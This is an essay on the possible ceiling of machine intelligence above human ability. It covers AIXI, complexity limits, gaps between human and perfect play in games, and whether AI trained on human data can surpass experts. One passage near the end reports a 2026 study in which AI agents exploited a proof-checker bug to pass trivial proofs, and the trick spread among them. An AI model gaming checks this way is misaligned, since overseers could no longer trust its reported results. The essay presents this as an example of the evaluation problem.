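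Chilson and Schwitzgebel saw no non-arbitrary way to weight tasks, and the Legg-Hutter score only partly solves this problem. Its weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. An interpreter of fixed length can translate between two languages, which limits the difference, but an interpreter of only 100 bits could still change a task's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The score also covers countless tasks that nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting it to tasks of human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about it.

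Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works like this:

1. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis and gives simpler worlds a higher prior, again using the weight 2⁻ᴷ.
2. After each observation, it updates the probabilities with the same rule that turned a wet street into evidence of rain.
3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn in each world, averages over the worlds by probability, and takes the first step of the best plan. Then it returns to step 2.

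AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. If it has two levers and has only ever pulled the left one, it will try the right one whenever the value of what it would learn exceeds the reward it would give up. No agent has a higher average reward across all tasks, though an agent specialised for one task can do better than AIXI at that task.

Nobody can build AIXI, because building it would require working out what every possible program eventually does, including programs that run for ever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about that program. This limit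 applies to every computer, but there is no sign that people can do any better.

Based on this theory, Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking current methods well beyond human level, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI marks the top of a continuous scale, and programmers can write algorithms that approach it and improve with more computation. Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of what AIXI does in step 2, and adding planning would supply something like step 3. They also mention practical weaknesses in today's models, including in robust planning and continual learning.

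AIXI is almost no evidence about how good a feasible machine could be. Its score would be the same whether the best feasible machine was slightly better than von Neumann or a million times better, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Similarly, the speed of light limits sprinters but doesn't help predict the 100 metres record. We also can't measure how far people fall short of AIXI, because the score, like AIXI itself, is uncomputable.

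A crude approximation of AIXI tries every program up to a certain length, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. A computer 34 million times more powerful could therefore extend the search by only 25 bits, about the length of three typed letters. If this were the only way to build a better mind, physics would leave almost no useful room above human ability. But Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails at nearly everything except toy problems, and that progress has come from better ways to search. How far artificial minds could exceed ours therefore depends on how much search methods can improve, which the theory of AIXI doesn't settle.

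### Could people understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be a higher kind of mind than ours. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers". His argument starts from another of Turing's discoveries, that one general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in this way, and that people can also create explanations of any kind. If so, a person could in principle understand anything that has an explanation. An artificial mind could be faster or have more memory, but people could use computers to add speed and memory to their own thinking.

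If Deutsch is right, nothing that can be explained is beyond human understanding in the way that algebra is beyond a cat's. But some things that people could do in principle would take far too long in practice. A person working through another brain's synaptic operations with a pencil, at one operation per second, would need about three million years to get through a single second of that brain's activity.

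In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects that people, unlike Turing's idealised machine, have limited time and space. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps work its way through human civilisation, but no such ant will exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. Gwern also imagines a worm with 302 neurons that argues no creature could surpass worms, since worms can compute anything a larger animal can.

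The remark about the notebooks identifies the weakest step in Deutsch's argument. The argument requires that people can form any explanation, but Turing's result guarantees only that a person could carry out the steps of any program. Someone can carry out steps without understanding what they achieve, just as a person can do long division correctly for years without knowing why it works.

Wolfram also believes that computation is universal, and even that most systems above a low threshold of complexity can do computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. He concludes that universality is the wrong basis for comparing minds. A general-purpose computer may need unlimited time and storage, whereas a brain has a fixed number of neurons and an adult can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory. This is one reason people generally can't run computer code in their heads.

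Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy as much as whether it can be computed at all. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence allows for this, since it requires only that people cannot do the work *in practice*. Quality superintelligence could therefore be possible even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle.

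### When problems get harder faster than minds get better

If efficiency is what matters, there is a different argument for a low ceiling. The time needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Better minds might therefore solve only slightly larger versions of such problems than we can.

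Gwern sets out the argument before attacking it. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are hard in this sense, so any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others and gain only slightly more reward, and the long-term consequences will be small. This would support the limited effect claim even if minds far better than ours were possible.

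The writer Ramez Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and so produce a mind at 100% of its level. Naam's calculation also holds the amount of computation fixed, and an AI could use more.

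Gwern's main objection is that exponential difficulty usually applies to the worst case and the perfect answer. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. All known methods that guarantee the shortest route take exponential time in the worst case, but researchers have found it for one list of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem, as engineers do when they paint lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot can always determine its position.

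Small advantages can also have large effects. A competitor who wins 94% of single games will win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. Gwern adds that brains already show diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but its advantage in catching mice is far less than elevenfold. Yet people, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have transformed the planet.

These replies defeat the general argument, because it needs every one of its steps and several are false for many important tasks. They don't show that the limits can be avoided for every task. Good ciphers, for example, are designed to be hard to break in nearly every case. Suppose that a cipher with a 256-bit key can be broken only by trying keys one at a time, and that an ordinary computer erases one bit for each try. At Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at body temperature, trying all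 the keys would take more energy than two trillion stars like the Sun emit in their lifetimes, so even the best possible mind could not do it, just as the best person could not.

Wolfram's computational irreducibility is a similar limit, because when a process allows no shortcuts, a cleverer mind's only advantage is speed. But Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", where shortcuts do exist. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating each day in between. Wolfram thinks science progresses by discovering more of these pockets. If there are infinitely many, people can't have found them all. That leaves room for better minds to find more, although the remaining shortcuts may not be very useful.

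### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity arguments rest largely on assumptions, because mathematicians have rarely been able to prove that a problem is hard. One of the most widely used assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions. With 30 variables there are about a billion choices, and each further variable doubles the number.

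Methods faster than checking every choice have existed for decades, but under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the steps required still grow exponentially. Every method would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where c is a fixed number greater than zero.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed assumptions of this sort, including SETH, a stronger version of ETH, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He thought that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, still described exponential difficulty as a reasonable conjecture, since 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force.

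In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted ETH, and SETH fell with it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2 to the power of O(n × log log n / √log n)

where O means "at most a constant times". The exponent is still large, but as a fraction of n it shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c can work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

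The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant, it is 0.66 for a puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. It therefore gives no advantage on any puzzle that could fit in a computer. The refutation also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

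An assumed limit on all minds was thus false, even though experts had tried for decades to get past it and many had built other results on it. This is a reason to be cautious about arguments for a low ceiling that rest on unproved assumptions. It is much weaker evidence that machines can find things people never could. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that within a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an elementary proof of only 18 pages. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. With more time or luck, people might have found such a short proof without AI.

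### Limits that turned out to be real

Other conjectured limits turned out to be real. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Changing the sign of some terms turns the permanent into the determinant, which is easy to compute. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. This limit applies to any mind that uses these operations to compute it, however intelligent that mind is.

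Multiplying two grids of numbers is an even clearer case. The school method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and columns, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. By 2024, after more than half a century of effort, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved the following month that 2.25 is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, which compute the answer through basic arithmetic operations.

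In this case, a known limit on all minds lies close to what people had achieved. Doubling n multiplied the work by 5.2 at the old exponent and multiplies it by 4.8 at the best possible one. An AI system closed this small gap completely. One exponent is a poor guide to intelligence in general, though, and locating the limit took a proof about this particular task. No comparable proof exists for designing a drug or inventing a physical theory.

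P versus NP remains open. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. His forecasts deserve only modest weight, because he admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that less than five years earlier he hadn't imagined AI would be finding his proofs for him.

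Most experts believe that P and NP are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. His odds went from 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1, so he treated the refutation as evidence for P = NP, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, and the later proof as evidence against it, with a ratio of about 1.3.

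If P = NP and someone found a practical algorithm, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, leaving enormous room to exceed human mathematicians. If P ≠ NP, the resulting limit probably applies to brains as well as computers. Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, points out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Fortnow sees much the same thing happening already, and is running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P = NP.

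## How far the best human players were from the best play

For most kinds of thinking, nobody can say what perfect performance would look like, so people have to argue about how far the best humans fall short of it. In games they can often measure the gap, because the score is objective and programs have overtaken the champions. Computers have worked out perfect play in a few games. The gap is tiny in some games and large in others.

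### Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. If one player's rating is D higher, that player's expected share is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

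According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The best program in July 2020 was rated 3558, 676 points higher. Under the Elo formula, it would score 98% against Carlsen at that peak, so he could expect about four draws and 96 losses in 100 games. This estimate is rough because the two ratings come from separate groups of players.

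### Checkers

Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor, dominated checkers (also called English draughts) from the 1950s until his death in 1995. He lost only seven of the thousands of games he played in his last 45 years, according to Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*. Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta. Tinsley played 59 games against Chinook in 1990, 1992 and 1994, winning five and drawing 52. He withdrew from the 1994 match because of illness.

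In one of the 1990 games, Tinsley told Schaeffer that he would regret the move Chinook had just made. The program was searching twenty moves ahead and evaluated its position as better, but it lost. It would have had to search sixty moves ahead to detect the mistake. Schaeffer attributes Tinsley's judgement to experience and relentless study.

In 2007 the Alberta team worked out the result of perfect play. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, describe a computation that began in 1989 and worked from both ends of the game:

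1. Starting from the end, the computers worked out the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion positions in all.
2. Starting from the opening, they searched forwards until the lines of play that mattered reached positions with a known result. To prove that one side can at least draw, they needed only one good move for that side at each turn, but had to consider every reply.
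3. They combined the results and found that if neither side makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or one in five million.

Tinsley fell short of perfection, since a perfect player never loses, but not by much. Suppose a perfect opponent had beaten him as often as Chinook did, twice in 59 games, and drawn the rest. Tinsley would have scored 48.3%, a gap of only 12 Elo points. This may understate the gap, because Chinook didn't punish every mistake and later became much stronger. But even if a perfect opponent could have beaten him in one game out of ten, the gap would be only 35 points.

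However, a player can score well from the starting position and still not know how to play many other positions. Grayson (2007) describes a position that checkers masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. Before the 1994 match, Chinook's searches also corrected several hundred positions in a library of published opening play. In one position with ten pieces, the winning side needs 279 moves, counting both players' moves, to force the win. Tinsley was close to perfect in the games he played, but nobody would expect a person to play every possible position that well.

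### Chess

Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. The best programs therefore have to stand in for perfect play. Their lead over the best human players gives a minimum for the gap between those players and perfect play, but the size of that lead depends heavily on which rating list one uses.

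The chess program Stockfish 18 is rated 3612 on the list for ordinary chess in *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives it 3829 and 4093 on lists for two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. The last column below applies the Elo formula as if each list used the same scale as human ratings.

| List | Rating of Stockfish 18 | Lead over Carlsen's best rating | Games Carlsen would need, on average, for one draw |
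|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3612 | 730 | 34 |
| First variant (Chess324) | 3829 | 947 | 117 |
| Second variant (Fischer random) | 4093 | 1,211 | 533 |

The same program can't be both 730 and 1,211 points better than Carlsen at roughly the same game. The developers of Stockfish explain that Elo ratings predict only differences, so whoever makes a list must fix one player's rating in advance, and different list makers do this differently. To put Stockfish on the human scale, a person would have to play it until he had at least a few draws and wins, which would now take far too long. Kaufman, in *elo ratings in stockfish*, adds that lists of programs are known to exaggerate differences in skill compared with human ratings, so the true lead may be smaller than the table suggests.

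Thinking time is another measure of the gap. When Stockfish 11 came out in 2020, its developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. Later versions are considerably stronger.

A perfect player might not be much stronger than today's top programs, which draw nearly all their games against one another from balanced openings. In Uski's test, reported in *Stockfish 17.1*, two recent versions of Stockfish drew 391 of 400 games. This suggests that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, and that the programs rarely make a losing mistake. If a perfect player beat Stockfish in one game in twenty and drew the rest, it would be only 17 Elo points ahead.

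However, draws between two versions of one program are weaker evidence than they look, because both versions may miss the same winning moves. One reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out in 2017 that people could still solve some endgame positions that the best programs could not, mainly "fortresses", in which the weaker side builds a barrier that the stronger side cannot break.

Draws also make progress harder to see. Pohl's *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* describes how Stockfish's testers switched to openings that favour one side, which was expected to cut draws from about 90% of games to about 50%. Programs are still improving on their developers' tests. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor.

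Another approach is to compare players' ratings with the size of their mistakes, as judged by a program, and extend the trend to a player who makes no mistakes. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has done this, and such estimates put perfect play somewhere around 3500 on the human scale. If so, Carlsen would draw about one game in 18 against a perfect player, and he would have covered about three-quarters of the Elo points between a beginner and perfect play. But like the estimates of the fastest possible sprint, this one extends a trend beyond the people who produced the data, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance.

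### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Before programs played well, professionals used to guess how many stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. A common answer was two or three, and perhaps one more if their lives depended on the result.

Go programs were once far too weak to test this. In 1997 the best one needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. In 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art even with a two-stone head start. In his farewell match against the South Korean program HanDol in December 2019, Lee won one of two games with a two-stone head start and lost the only game on equal terms.

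The professionals' guess was therefore quite good, though probably a little optimistic. If the best people need about two stones against programs, they need at least as many against a perfect player, and three or more is plausible. In an even game, the player who moves second gets about seven points in compensation, so a whole extra move is worth about 14. Two stones are then worth roughly 21 points and three stones 35, on a board with 361 points.

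The programs themselves are not perfect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional in normal play. His strategy, which another program had discovered, was to slowly surround a group of KataGo's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere. KataGo failed to defend the group, a blunder that a good amateur would notice.

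### Poker

Poker needs a different measure because even a perfect player loses many hands to bad cards. Researchers calculate how much a program would lose per hand, on average, to an opponent who knew its strategy and exploited every weakness in it.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold 'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, would lose on average less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand to an opponent who played perfectly against it. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets, and someone who folds every hand loses three-quarters of one per hand. Cepheus's losses would be so small compared with the effect of luck that a person could play against it for 12 hours a day for 70 years without being able to tell that it isn't perfect.

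Nobody has calculated the same figure for a human champion, but there is some indirect evidence. In 2007 the journalist Kenneth Chang reported that Polaris, an earlier Alberta program, was about to play two professionals for $50,000. The professionals narrowly won, and an improved version of Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals the following year. Programs of that period had much larger weaknesses than Cepheus, so players who only roughly matched them probably missed many chances to exploit those weaknesses.

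Perfect play in this sense guarantees the best result against the toughest opponent, but it doesn't guarantee the largest profit from a weak one. A player who notices that an opponent folds too often can win more from them than Cepheus would. Similarly, a checkers program that never loses could still get better at leading people into mistakes.

### How long machines took to pass us

AI Impacts has also estimated how long programs took to cross the human range. It covers checkers in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Its list of articles (2020) includes results for the video game StarCraft and for ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

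| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to above the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Beginner (by 1961) to about Tinsley's level (1994) | More than 33 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) to above the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

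Some of the dates are uncertain. The starting date for chess comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and the checkers dates come mostly from Wikipedia articles that disagree with one another.

These times bear on the dispute over how wide the human range is, but AI Impacts doesn't use them to estimate how far ability extends above it. In both checkers and chess, programs took decades to reach the level of the best human. Checkers programs then had almost nothing left to gain in games from the starting position, and the Alberta team reached perfect play 13 years later. Chess programs are still improving two decades after they passed the champions. A long crossing of the human range is therefore about as likely when there is little room above it as when there is a lot, so it is almost no evidence of how much room there is.

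How long programs take to cross the range of human skill also depends on their method. A Slate Star Codex reader noted that early chess programs tried every sequence of moves to a certain depth. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further ahead for each player means examining 900 times as many positions, or at best 30 times as many if the program skips lines that can't affect its choice. Even a 30-fold increase takes about five doublings of computer speed, or ten years if speed doubles every two. Chess programs therefore crossed the range slowly partly because their progress depended on how quickly computers improved. AlphaGo crossed it much faster because it had learned which moves to ignore.

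### Learning from the programs

Part of the gap between champions and programs is knowledge that people can acquire. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties.

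Human brains had not changed in those few years, so the professionals of 2015 must have been playing below what their brains allowed. Some of the improvement could come from memorised openings, but those are still knowledge the earlier players lacked. The best human performance on record can therefore fall well short of the human limit, even in a game that people have studied for more than two thousand years.

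Chess ratings would not reveal an improvement of this kind, because nobody's rating rises if everyone improves equally. When programs passed the best human in 2006, the record rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Carlsen's later peak was only 31 points higher, but his rivals had studied with programs too. AI Impacts thinks his peak was probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, and mentions that he called AlphaZero, DeepMind's program, his "hero". To detect progress by a whole population, researchers have to judge the quality of the moves, as Shin and colleagues did.

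In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach leading players ideas from AlphaZero. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas absent from human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then attempted chess positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions, but the result suggests that people can learn a few of AlphaZero's ideas.

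Most of the gap in chess probably comes from limits on human capacity rather than missing knowledge. Grandmasters have studied with programs for decades and still have almost no chance against them. A player who understands why a sacrifice works must still check the consequences during the game, and a program can examine millions of positions in the time a person takes to examine a few. Knowledge and capacity also overlap, because if a program's knowledge would take a thousand years to learn, a person lacks the capacity to acquire it.

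### Why games may mislead

Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, says in Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance against AI* that researchers chose games because they are "a constrained kind of environment where we can make progress". The rules never change, and every possible move is known in advance. A program can also simulate the result of a move perfectly, whereas an engineer simulating a bridge has to worry whether the simulation is accurate.

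Feedback in chess is also quick and almost free. Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Someone who looked at one position every second for 16 hours a day would see fewer than two billion in 80 years. Mathematics shares some of this advantage where a computer can check proofs, but a doctor testing a treatment may wait years for a single result. In work where practice is slow and expensive, programs may therefore be unable to get as far ahead of people as they have in chess.

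Games may also understate how much room there is above the best humans in other fields. Once two checkers players both avoid mistakes, additional ability has no effect on the score. In invention, however, there is room to improve an engine until it reaches physical limits.

The games that people play seriously are a biased sample of tasks. Adults don't hold championships in noughts and crosses, because too many of them would play perfectly, or in games so complicated that practice makes no difference. Popular games tend to be ones in which good players can keep improving for most of a lifetime, so almost every game with records of its best players leaves most players room to improve.

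## What AI trained on human work has done beyond the best humans

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so the quality of human games did not limit it. Language models, by contrast, begin by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. The human-data cap is the hypothesis that AI trained on human work cannot go far beyond the best human work. If this is true, AI progress could plateau.

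### Why there might be a cap

The simplest reason to doubt that AI trained on human work can surpass the best humans is that imitation alone can't improve on what it imitates. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem for programs that learn by watching an expert. Experts make mistakes, and a perfect imitator makes the same ones, so the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the program. Imitation should also be hardest for the most important work, such as founding a new branch of mathematics, because very few people have done it and a program therefore has few examples to learn from.

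Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", proposed by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force over thousands of years by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them. A language model receives those concepts ready-made. Lerchner hypothesizes that it can recombine them but not discover new basic ones, because that takes a mind that experiences the world and can connect symbols to it. If so, AI's apparent superiority would come only from speed and memory. Even a system that did form new concepts about nature would have to wait for experiments to test them.

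Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That is probably right, but no person who knew only the science of 1600 could have done so either. It took many people about three centuries, with the help of new instruments and experiments. We would expect the model to fail whether or not the barrier exists, so the example is weak evidence for the barrier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is whether an AI system could find general relativity with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

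Evaluation is also a problem, because builders have to tell better answers from worse ones to improve a system, and people can't reliably grade work they don't understand. Benchmarks written by people stop being useful once a model gets nearly everything right. Nobody has yet designed a practical test of *general* ability for systems well above the human level.

### Predicting people and being one

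Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, and the argument from copying does not account for this. Suppose a web page says "1,517 = 37 × 41". Its author could pick two prime numbers and multiply them. A model predicting what follows the equals sign has to work out which primes give 1,517. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them from their product in a reasonable time.

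Predicting the text of scientific papers poses similar problems. A chemist can read the result of an experiment off an instrument and write it down, but a model that predicts the result from the description of the method needs to know some chemistry, perhaps more than the chemist does. Training rewards every improvement in prediction, including any that require more ability than the people who wrote the text had.

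This shows that ability beyond the human level would improve performance on the training task, but not that any model will reach that level. A model might only learn to predict some plausible number as the result, and no amount of training text will enable it to factor numbers if factoring them takes more computation than it can do.

### A chess player better than its teachers

Imitators can also beat their sources by averaging out mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). For example, if 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split equally among six blunders, a model that copies the players faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time. But if the model always plays the most common move, it finds the best one every time.

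Programmers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts the players would. As the temperature falls towards zero, it chooses the most likely move more often. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their idealised setting a faithful copy at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player in its data, because its expected result is the average of the players' results.

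They then trained small language models on human games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion available from 2023. The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and the final result, without the rules or any picture of the board. Each model learned from games by players below a certain rating.

| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
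|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on 1500 |

With a lead of 500 rating points, the model would score about 95% against the best player it had learned from, according to the Elo formula, which should be roughly right for the similar system used here. Most of its advantage came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points for an average move, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where people tend to blunder.

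The third model played no better than the people it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games lacked variety. In common positions, the stronger players' moves differed less from one another. Random slips may explain why a player rated 1000 plays worse than one rated 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Averaging removes only the mistakes that players don't share, so if 60% of players had made the same mistake in the position above, the model would have made it every time.

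The experiment therefore shows that a model can outperform the people it imitates. But it is only weak evidence against the idea that human data limits how good a model can get, since a rating of 1500 is far below a master's. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested other ways a model could outperform the sources of its training data. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote.

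- When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on all of them answered over 80% of questions correctly.
- When the experts shared misconceptions, averaging was not enough. But a model could still become almost perfect if there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about what he or she knew.
- Some questions needed facts from two experts, such as where a person was born and who runs that town. No single expert could answer them. A model that had to reply at once got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate step, it got over 60%.

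The last result is the most relevant to research, where discoveries often combine facts that different people know. The model in that test was tiny by current standards, so its score is little evidence of what a large one can do. But Abreu and colleagues point out that their scheme does not cover discovering skills that none of the experts had.

### Feedback that nobody wrote

New skills can come from trial and error, if something other than human judgement separates success from failure. In chess the rules decide who won. In programming a computer can run the code, and in mathematics it can check a proof. Developers can use this in a loop, much as AlphaZero did:

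1. The model proposes many answers to a problem.
2. A search, a longer chain of reasoning or an automatic checker picks out answers better than the model's usual first attempt.
3. The developers train the model on the better answers, which improves its first attempts, and they repeat the process with harder problems.

Step 2 is essential because, as Genewein and colleagues report, models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to stop improving or get worse. With a good filter, the amount of training material depends on how much computing power the developers have, not on how much people have written.

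Bad filters are another form of the evaluation problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents told the others that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If training had rewarded those "proofs", it would have taught the agents to exploit the bug without improving their mathematics.

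The human-data cap should be weakest where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Mathematics is therefore the place to look for evidence against the cap, but it is a poor guide to fields such as history or management. Mathematics also avoids much of the abstraction barrier, because a mathematician can test a new concept without waiting for an experiment.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and Riemann conjectured that all of them, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any point stays close to the value given by a known formula. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject.

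In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to work on the problem. Claude didn't solve it, but it improved on what people had proved about how many of the zeros lie on the line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to check its work, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, saw no way for these approaches to prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic described the result as extending mathematicians' existing ideas, sometimes in surprising ways.

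The full proof came in November by a different route, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it as 17 million lines of Lean. A program that accepts a proof might be checking the wrong statement, as in the simulated conference. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. They stated the hypothesis in a separate file, used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. They certified the proof as correct a day after the announcement.

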